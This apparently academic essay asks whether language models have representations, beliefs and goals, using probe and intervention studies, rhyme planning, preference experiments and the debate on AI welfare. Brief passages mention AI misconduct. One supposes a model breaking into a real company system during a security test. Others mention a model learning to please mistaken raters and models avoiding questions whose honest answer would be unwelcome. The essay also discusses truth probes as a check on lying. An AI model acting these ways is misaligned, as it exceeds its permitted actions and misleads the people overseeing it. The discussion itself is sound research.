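An accurate probe shows that the activations carry information about the feature, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also be detecting information that is easy to get from the input itself. In one study, probes read the age, gender, education and social status of users from the activations of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a simple classifier on the words of the same conversations and reached 92 to 98 per cent without using the model's activations. The users were role-played characters whose lines revealed these facts, so the probes' accuracy does not show whether the model represents its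 users.

To test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds in its activations, researchers *intervene* by changing those activations and observing the output. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers change the activations that a probe reads as plural and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was using those activations to track grammatical number.

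The philosopher Jacqueline Harding combines these tests in three conditions for an inner state to represent a feature. The state must carry information about the feature, the network must use that information in its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the feature. Harding tests for use by intervening on the state and checking whether the network does worse, according to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025).

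The condition about misrepresentation is easy to overlook. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about research into how networks work internally, gives the hypothetical example of activations that usually occur when a horse is in view but sometimes also occur when there is a cow at night. Someone who labels them by correlation will call them "horse or cow at night", and under that label the network never makes a mistake. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again. The dialogue suggests asking what training shaped the activations to detect. One reader preferred to look at what the network goes on to predict. If the network sees a cow at night and confidently predicts that turning on a torch will reveal a horse's coat, it has mistaken the cow for a horse.

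### The Othello experiment

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment to combine probes with interventions. The experiment uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

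Li and colleagues trained a small language model on 20 million computer-generated games made up of random legal moves. Each game was recorded as a list of squares, such as "F5, D6, C3". The model received no information about the rules, the board or which squares were next to each other. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. The error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues left out of the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so the model had not simply memorised games.

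A list of moves shows which squares have discs on them, but knowing a disc's current colour requires tracking every change. Li and colleagues trained nonlinear probes to read from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for such probes on an untrained network of the same design.

They then tested whether the model used this information. In the middle of a game, they adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They repeated the change in each later layer, because those layers also use activations that the first edit left unchanged. If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal ones among them and the legal ones missing. Judged by the altered board,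 the model's predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, so memorisation of similar positions cannot explain the result.

The edited state meets Harding's condition about misrepresentation because it represents a white disc as black, which leads the model to predict moves that would be illegal in the actual game. The state is also descriptive by Shea's definitions, because it normally helps the model by matching the position that the moves have produced, and it does not help produce that position.

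### "Mine" and "yours"

*Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a nonlinear probe is powerful enough to have computed the board from traces of the moves, so doubt remained about whether the network itself represented the board. Linear probes can compute much less, but those that Li and colleagues tried were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong feature. The model codes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. This makes sense for a model that has to predict moves for both sides, since it can use the same rule for both.

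The original linear probes failed because finding a disc's colour requires multiplying two values, and a linear probe can only add weighted activations. Let *m* be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let *t* be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1.

When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to sort squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent. Editing also became simpler, because they could turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 errors. Garg's test also supports their reading. A classifier based on who placed each disc, ignoring later colour changes, labels 81 per cent of squares correctly in the "mine" and "yours" coding. The linear probe closes more than nine-tenths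 of the gap between 81 and 100 per cent, so it must be detecting the colour changes. When squares are coded as black and white, the linear probe does worse than the classifier.

The model relies on more than its representation of the board. From about the middle of a game, it often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where that representation is fully correct. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a rougher method may be enough. But editing the representation still changes the predicted moves in these late positions, which suggests that the model uses several mechanisms in parallel.

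### Newer tests

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they also learned the layout of the board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), however, warns that probes can make a model seem to understand a game better than it does, because they are designed to find what a network encodes, not how it uses that information.

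Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They took networks that already predicted Othello moves well and trained them further on small tasks in which every possible board had a random label, 0 or 1. Different games can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should give those games the same label. One of the networks was a transformer, the type behind most language models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no earlier Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The networks already trained on Othello tended to confuse boards that allowed the same legal moves.

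They found something similar with a network trained on ten million simulated solar systems, which predicted orbits almost perfectly. They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet and looked for the formula that best described its answers. The formula was different for each of five sets of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. A comparison model given the planets' true masses, positions and velocities recovered the law every time.

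These results are compatible with the intervention results, because Vafa and colleagues tested what a network relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples, whereas Li and colleagues tested what its activations do in the original task. But they do limit the comparison with belief. Someone who believes there is an umbrella in the closet can use that belief for almost any purpose, while the Othello model seems to use its board state mainly to find the next move. In that respect, the board state is closer to the frog's signal than to a person's belief.

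### Directions, neurons and formats

The vehicle of "mine" in the Othello model is a direction, so the information may be spread over many *neurons*, the individual units of a network. A single neuron can also be a vehicle. In the two-activation example above, the weights (1, 0) would define a direction that uses only the first neuron. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found both kinds of vehicle in Llama 2. Linear probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from its activations, and some individual neurons also tracked place or time. Probes find only the features that researchers think to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* avoids this limitation because it doesn't need labelled examples. It breaks activations down into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once.

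Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that there is no reason to expect a model to have only one kind of representational vehicle, since even a natural language has both names and sentences. Some content may lie in the direction of an activation vector and some in the distances between vectors. Formats can also differ. The number for a word in a model's vocabulary is an arbitrary label, like a name. An *analogue* format mirrors some structure in the world, so that similar vectors stand for similar things. An analogue format becomes *structural* representation only if the network also computes with the relations between the vectors.

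Transformers have a step called *attention*, which compares the vectors for different words and lets each word's vector take in information from earlier ones. Mallory contrasts them with the older recurrent network, which compresses everything it has read into one vector and has no operation for comparing the vectors of individual words. So even if both networks contained the same similarities between vectors, those similarities could be representations in the transformer but only by-products in the recurrent network.

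Vehicles also have to show which feature belongs to which thing. The Othello model can have separate "mine" and "yours" directions for each square because the squares never change, which is much like giving every square its own role vector in Smolensky's scheme. But a text can mention any number of things, so a language model needs a more flexible method. Attention is part of that method. It lets the vector for "square" in "a green square and a blue circle" take in "green" from the word before it. In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt reported that sufficiently large models also use tag vectors, with one tag in the activations for "green" and "square" and another in those for "blue" and "circle". Like a role vector, such a tag keeps track of a thing within the text but does not determine which thing in the world the text is about.

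### Do language models meet the theories of content?

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) take five conditions from the main philosophical theories of content and argue that language models satisfy all of them.

| Condition | Some of their evidence |
|---|---|
| Inner states carry information about the world | Probes read the Othello board |
| They affect what the system does | Editing the board changes the predicted moves |
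| They support ordinary patterns of reasoning | A network learning clock arithmetic first memorised answers, then developed a general method |
| Their structure matches what they represent | After seeing examples that paired reds with their numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could match blues to theirs |
| A process of selection produced them | Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors |

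The last condition comes from theories like Millikan's. Natural selection works on random mutations, whereas training adjusts weights in whatever direction reduces error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, and that seems right. Those theories require a process that keeps things because of what they do, and learning in animals doesn't work by random mutation either.

The evidence in the table comes from several networks, so it doesn't show that any single state of a large language model meets all five conditions. The Othello board comes closest, but Goldstein and Levinstein note that the rules of Othello, like a grammar, permit some sequences of moves and not others. The board could therefore count as a feature of the text. They also accept that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of the conditions to some degree. Their case is strong evidence that language models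 have inner representations, but it doesn't settle whether these are about the world or only about words.

### The world or the words

Williams asks what a network's inner states represent under structural theories, which hold that a state represents things by sharing a structure with them. Researchers have found many such matches. For instance, the activations for "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" differ from one another in roughly the way the colours do. But people also write about similar colours in similar ways, so the model may rely on a match with these patterns in writing, and the match with the colours may only be a side effect.

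Williams, like Shea, requires the system to exploit the match. Its processing must be sensitive to the relations between its inner states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the world.

There is some evidence that a model's output is sensitive to the relation between a country's vector and its capital's. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that when a model names the capital of Poland, certain layers add a vector that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

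Success is harder to assess because it depends on what the model's task is. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. "Warsaw" would then be the wrong answer to a question about the capital but still the best prediction of what people would write. Williams decides which task a model has by looking at how it was trained. Training by prediction favours probable words, whether or not they are true, whereas training by reward can favour true answers *because* they are true, if the people who score them care about truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion. Like Williams, they deny that a structural match is enough to connect a model's vectors with the world.

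A model trained only by prediction could still use a representation of the world as a step towards its predictions. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. Williams proposes testing this by adjusting a model's activations to match more closely either the real capitals or the cities that people mention most often with each country, perhaps Sydney for Australia and Lagos for Nigeria. Whichever adjustment improved the model's predictions more would show which match the model relies on.

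In 2023 Yida Chen and colleagues shifted two models' activations for cities away from values that matched the cities' real latitude and longitude. Both models became much worse at naming the countries the cities were in, which suggests that they use the match with real locations. But the researchers made no comparison with word statistics, and they scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had been trained only to predict text.

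### Truth or fit to text

A state can represent the world without being a belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate model of the world. The standard of correctness for a belief, unlike a fantasy, is truth. For a model trained by prediction, they say, the standard is how well its states help it fit the training text. A false but simpler picture of the world would meet that standard if it led to better predictions.

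This argument proves less than it seems to. Natural selection doesn't favor truth for its own sake either, yet for Millikan the frog's signal is false when a pellet triggers it, because such signals led to food only when food was there. Similarly, the network's representation of the Othello board exists because it improved predictions, and it did so by being accurate. Goldstein and Levinstein say that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. The argument is stronger for ordinary writing, which contains popular errors as well as facts. A state that tracked what people generally say might predict such writing better than one that tracked the truth.

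Truth probes seem to offer a direct test of whether a network's inner states represent truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations that true and false statements produce, and reported that language models represent truth along a single direction. Garg found that in two of their sets of statements, which compare the sizes of numbers, the wording alone reveals whether a statement is true up to 99 per cent of the time. But wording cannot explain why probes trained on those comparisons were right 97 per cent of the time about whether a Spanish word had a given English translation, since a classifier trained on the wording did no better than chance on the translations.

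Something in the activations therefore distinguishes true from false statements across very different subjects. It may do so by tracking what is widely accepted, since people mostly write what is true about such simple matters. Popular misconceptions would be a better test because they are widely accepted but false.

In 2024 Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for calling an inner state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. The results on translation are good evidence of accuracy and uniformity. Coherence requires, among other things, that the state not mark both a statement and its negation as true. Encouragingly, Garg found that probes trained on statements about cities and their negations classified negated translations correctly at least 96 per cent of the time. Testing use requires intervening on the state, as in the Othello experiments.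 A state that met all four standards would do much of what a belief does. Hofweber and colleagues could still say that training had shaped it only to predict text, but that claim would be about the state's history rather than how it works.

Hofweber and colleagues measure the strength of a model's beliefs from its answers rather than its activations. They ask the model whether *p* is true, then divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", counting other ways of agreeing and disagreeing. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the model's credence in *p* is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. They acknowledge that this method fails if the model can lie. A truth probe doesn't depend on the model's answers, so a gap between the two measures could reveal that the answers don't reflect the model's inner states.

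They do not think that all language models lack beliefs. If people score a model's answers partly for truthfulness, truth can become a standard for its inner states. Giving the model a camera or training it on texts selected for being true might have the same effect. They also mention the objection that people reward answers they *believe* to be true, so a model might learn to satisfy its raters even when they are wrong.

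That problem is smaller when a program does the scoring, for instance by running the model's code or checking its arithmetic, because no rater's opinion affects the result. Even then, rewarding correct answers gives an inner state the function of being true only if the training works through that state. If the model already has a direction that separates true statements from false ones, and training makes its answers depend more on that direction, the direction gains that function. But if training only teaches the model to sound more careful, its inner states are no closer to being beliefs than before.

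## Do AI systems have states that aim to change the world?

The Othello model's board state and the truth directions in language models are, if anything, descriptive. A directive state would have to help bring about what it represents. The obvious place to look for one is in systems trained by reward, a method called *reinforcement learning*, because they learn to act in ways that earn more reward over time.

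### Reward, value and action

In reinforcement learning, the *reward* is a number that the system receives after each action. The *value* of an action is the total reward expected from taking it and then continuing to act, with later rewards usually counting for less. The system estimates these values and uses the estimates to choose its actions.

Suppose a cleaning robot is in a hall. It estimates the value of sweeping the hall at 2.5 and the value of opening the kitchen door at 2. It normally takes the action with the higher estimate, but it occasionally tries another, and this time it opens the door. The reward is 0, but the robot is now in the kitchen, where its best action has an estimated value of 10. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the formula that a common method, Q-learning, uses to measure the error in the old estimate:

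R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward, Q(s, a) is the estimate for the action just taken, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. The factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7. If the algorithm corrects the estimate by a tenth of the error, the estimate rises from 2 to 2.7, and the next time the robot is in the hall it will normally open the door. Opening the door brought no reward, but its estimate rose because the estimate for the best action in the kitchen is high.

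The reward resembles a desire in that it cannot be inaccurate. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, point out that two systems in the same surroundings can have different reward functions without either being more accurate. But the reward comes from outside the robot and arrives only after the action. It changes what the robot does later without being an order, much as a tip may change how a waiter serves the next table.

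The value estimate is harder to classify, because it drives action but the algorithm corrects it like a prediction. Rusanen and colleagues treat such estimates as goal-directed representations, which succeed by earning reward rather than by being accurate. That is a fair description of the whole system's purpose, but the estimate also has its own correctness condition, separate from earning reward. If the estimate for opening the door were 1,000, the robot would open the door just as it does at 2.7, but the algorithm would still lower the estimate.

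The estimate for opening the door also isn't an instruction to open it. An estimate of 2.7 leads the robot to open the door only because the estimate for sweeping is 2.5. If sweeping were at 3, the robot would stay in the hall. The estimate is therefore more like a belief about how good an action would be, and the directive state is whatever results from the comparison and gets the door open. On Ward's test, even that state is a representation only if it could open the door in different ways, for instance by pushing harder when the door sticks. If it can only send one fixed signal to a motor, it is a trigger instead. The robot doesn't need to represent reward as something to pursue, because its rule is to take the action with the highest estimate.

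Other systems separate these roles more clearly. R-Max, an algorithm Butlin also describes, keeps one table of what each action leads to and another of the reward in each situation, and it uses both to search ahead for the best sequence of actions. If the kitchen stops yielding any reward, changing one entry in the reward table changes every plan that passes through the kitchen. The Q-learning robot would have to unlearn its estimates step by step. R-Max is therefore closer to a thirsty person who stops wanting water on learning that it is contaminated. But R-Max learns its reward table from experience, so that table is also partly a prediction.

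### Does training by reward produce agents?

Butlin argues that systems are agents if they are trained by reward, but not if they are trained by *supervised learning*, in which the feedback gives the correct answer to each input. He starts from Dretske's theory of action. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets has an inner state that correlates with red pellets, and it learns to peck when in that state partly because of the correlation. For Dretske, this is enough to make the pecking an action.

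Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets these conditions. In training, AlexNet assigned probabilities to 1,000 labels for each picture, and an algorithm adjusted its weights to make the correct label more probable. Some pattern of activations came to cause the answer "panda" because it correlated with pictures of pandas. AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

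According to Butlin, AlexNet has no way to learn from what its answers lead to, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. The robot's actions do affect what it encounters next, and it learned to use this by opening the door to get to the kitchen. Butlin proposes that something is an agent if and only if it acts selectively because of a learning process that is sensitive to such effects and promotes reward over a series of actions.

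On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends on its history. If engineers used supervised learning to make a second robot copy everything the first one does, the copy would not be an agent, because its training did not depend on the results of its actions. That seems right if the copy is just a long list of situations and responses, but it is much less plausible if the copy has developed the same value estimates and compares them in the same way, since its inner states would then bring about the same outcomes just as flexibly.

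Butlin applies the argument to language models trained only to predict the next word. In that training, the model's guess has no effect on the text that follows, so the model cannot learn to choose one word for the sake of later ones. Butlin allows that it might learn to look ahead at possible continuations, but denies that this would be agency if it served only to predict the next word. When a chatbot is trained by reward, by contrast, each word it writes becomes part of the text it continues from, and a score for the whole answer can reward an early word for what it led to. There is therefore a good case that chatbots trained this way are agents by Butlin's standard. But Butlin's "goals" are standards for judging what a whole system does, and a system can be subject to such a standard even if no state inside it represents the goal.

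### An author's goals

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, suggests a possible way to find beliefs and desires in a network whose parts are unlabeled. A belief is a part of the network's state that has high mutual information with its past observations. A desire is a part that is independent of those observations but has high mutual information with the network's actions.

Suppose a robot waiter brings tea and coffee equally often, regardless of what its camera shows, and the cup is equally often on its left or its right. The state that tracks the cup's position carries 1 bit of information about what the camera has shown. The state that determines the drink carries 0 bits about what the camera has shown and 1 bit about which drink arrives. This fits the proposal well, but the cup state also carries 1 bit about which way the robot reaches. Both states therefore carry information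 about what the robot does, and they differ only in that the drink state is independent of the robot's observations.

That condition works poorly for language models, because their goals usually come from the prompt. If a customer asks for tea, the state that makes the robot fetch tea carries full information about the request, so it would not count as a desire. A random setting that chooses between "big" and "large" is independent of the input and affects the output, but nobody would call it a desire. The measure picks out some typical desires but doesn't explain what makes them directive.

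Andreas argues that language models represent the beliefs and goals of the people whose text they continue. One example is a network that other researchers had trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single neuron tracked whether a review was favourable, and fixing that neuron at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints. The neuron represents an actual reviewer's attitude when the network reads, but when the network writes there is no reviewer, and the neuron helps to determine the review's attitude. Andreas concludes that a model can simulate an agent in this way without being an agent with aims of its own.

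### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence that a language model works towards something it has not yet written comes from poetry. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one that compared the man's hunger to "a starving rabbit". Activations for "rabbit" were already present before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed these activations, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added activations for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a word in this way made the line end with it 70 per cent of the time.

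In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a plan must both cause a later word and shape the words before it so that the later word fits. They tested this with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an". In Qwen-3, a family of open models, suppressing the activations for "accountant" and similar words made the correct "an" less likely. With couplets, the same models often identified a rhyme early, but the rhyme seldom shaped the rest of the line.

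Researchers disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing activations at the end of the first line in 23 open models changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, and calls this kind of planning universal. But when *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the model ended its line with "a crunchy habit" and showed no sign of having planned that ending.

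Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, help to explain the disagreement. They copied activations from one poem into another with a different rhyme. In the larger Gemma-3-27B, copying them at the line break produced the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In the other models it had almost no effect, even where a probe could read the rhyme at that point. Those models kept using information from the last word of the first line. Maar and colleagues also made changes at that word, which may alter what the model has to rhyme with rather than a plan.

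### Is the rhyme a goal or a forecast?

Claude learned partly by predicting text, so its "rabbit" state could be a forecast of how the line will end. The words before "rabbit" would then be those most likely in a line with that ending. Such a forecast would tend to come true simply because the model that makes it also writes the line.

The state looks directive by Ward's test. The activations for "green" led to that word through different lines in different poems, so they did not trigger one fixed string of words.

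The answer is more complicated on Shea's definitions, which depend on how the state has helped the model to succeed. When the model was learning to predict couplets that people had written, a state that anticipated "rabbit" helped because the poet had written "rabbit". The state did nothing to put the word there, so it was descriptive. When the model writes its own couplet, the state helps by producing the word. If training by reward then favours couplets that rhyme, it can preserve the state because it helps to produce the rhyme, which gives the state directive content too. In a chatbot like Claude, the state is therefore most plausibly a forecast when the model reads a poem and a goal when it writes one, much as Shea's place cell can represent either where the rat is or where it is to go. In a model trained only to predict text, the state would have the effects of a goal, but training would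 have kept it only because its forecasts were accurate.

Researchers could test this better by creating a mismatch, inserting a few words into the second line that make "rabbit" an unlikely but still possible ending. If the state is only a forecast, it should weaken and give way to a likelier word, whereas a goal should persist and lead the model to choose words that get back to "rabbit". The "green" experiment suggests a goal, since the first line made a rhyme likely and the model wrote towards "green" anyway. But the researchers had forced those activations on the model, which may have prevented a forecast from adjusting.

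### Consistent preferences

A planned rhyme lasts for one line. To look for more lasting aims, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a *utility*, a number for each outcome, that would explain the choices. Because models sometimes answer inconsistently, each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

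Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a score on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages are 1.5 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the score is 1 and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Such utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with a quarter of all sets of three outcomes for a model that chose at random. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

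Mazeika and colleagues mostly recorded what models said they preferred, and the answers had no consequences. Consistent answers are good evidence of a stable ranking but weak evidence of desire. A judge at a dog show can rank dogs consistently without wanting any of them, and a model can likewise say consistently which outcome is better without tending to bring it about.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious work, such as alphabetising long lists, and questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and Wang and colleagues argue that the aims of training do not explain many of them. Choices like these are better evidence of directive states because they affect what the model does next. The preferences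 could still come from imitating people, who also dislike tedious work, but a preference acquired by imitation can guide behaviour as well as any other.

A model that chooses inconsistently may still have preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model may have several coherent rankings that compete. Suppose a third of its answers follow the order A, B, C, a third follow B, C, A, and a third follow C, A, B. It will then choose A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. These majority choices are circular, even though each ranking is consistent. This leaves open whether a model with three rankings has any preferences of its own.

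### Long tasks and stable goals

Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that language models have robust dispositions to act inconclusive. They consider *coding agents*, language models that can edit files, run programs and correct their own mistakes. A belief about what the code does and a desire to meet the user's request would naturally explain such an agent's behaviour. However, the user sets the goal, each session starts without memories of earlier sessions, and a small change in wording can change what the model does. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious problem. They suggest that each session might contain a separate agent with its own desires, or that a single aim, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied behaviour.

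The first of these doubts is weak. Anscombe's shopper may get his list from his wife, but he still intends to buy what is on it. Newer evidence also strengthens the case that models can pursue a goal for a long time. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks models can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled people, and that length has grown rapidly. To finish a long task, a model usually has to find other ways to reach the same result when earlier attempts fail, which is what Ward's test checks for. But METR measures whether models succeed, and a model could succeed at every task without wanting anything after the session ends.

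Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, adds that a system that has goals and calculates how to achieve them is an agent only if those goals also cohere to some degree. A guest at a buffet may want both to eat a lot and to impress friends. If the weight she gives each aim changes from one minute to the next, her actions will undo each other, however well she plans them. Theories that attribute goals on the basis of behaviour already include this requirement, because incoherent behaviour gives no basis for attributing a clear goal. Theories that locate goals in inner states have to add it, because each state could have its content whether or not it fits with the others.

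Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, and people often fall short of it. Still, the preference studies leave out whether a system's preferences stay coherent as it acts over time. A coding agent might rank speed above readability whenever someone asks, yet spend an hour making a program faster and the next hour undoing that work to make the program easier to read. To find coherent goals, researchers would need to follow the agent's trade-offs through a long task and, ideally, find the mechanism that keeps them steady.

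Even when a model's behaviour is clearly directed at something, its aim can be hard to separate from its beliefs. Suppose a model is told that a security test is a simulation, and during the test it breaks into a company's real computer system. It may have believed the system was not real, or it may have suspected it was real and cared only about finishing the test. Its actions could look the same in both cases.

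### Desires and welfare

Directive states may also matter morally. On one leading theory of welfare, someone's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies their desires. If AI systems have desires, the theory seems to imply that things can go well or badly for them.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) argues that some existing systems may already have states that aim to change the world. It focuses on *language agents*, which combine a language model with files that record the agent's observations, plans and goals in ordinary sentences. In a simulated town called Smallville, researchers gave one such agent the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked them what they would like to do and worked their suggestions into its plans. The paper argues that, on most theories of desire, this agent wants the party to take place. The sentence that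 records the goal is a statement of the form "You desire that…", but it works as an instruction, just as a parent who says "We don't eat peas with our fingers" is telling a child not to do it.

According to the hedonic theory of desire, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to come about, so a system that cannot feel anything has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a person could act purely from duty without any pleasure, and that if aliens visited Earth, we could learn what they wanted before we knew whether they were conscious.

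These replies make it plausible that desire doesn't require consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept the further claim that satisfying an unconscious system's desires is good *for* it, though they don't say they have proved that any AI system has welfare. Those who reject this claim hold that nothing can benefit or harm a system unless there is something it is like to be that system. On their view, cancelling the party in Smallville would frustrate the agent's goal without making anything worse for the agent.

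Defenders of the theory also have to explain which directive states are desires. The command that raises an arm is directive, but nobody thinks that a person's life goes worse each time such a command fails. Shea's requirement of coherence may help, since a desire that matters to welfare should belong to the whole agent and have some stable weight among its other aims. But if each session of a chatbot is a separate agent, its desires last only as long as the conversation, and a developer could satisfy more desires by starting more sessions with easy requests. Anyone who finds it absurd that this would increase welfare has a reason to doubt either that these states are desires or that welfare consists only in satisfying desires.
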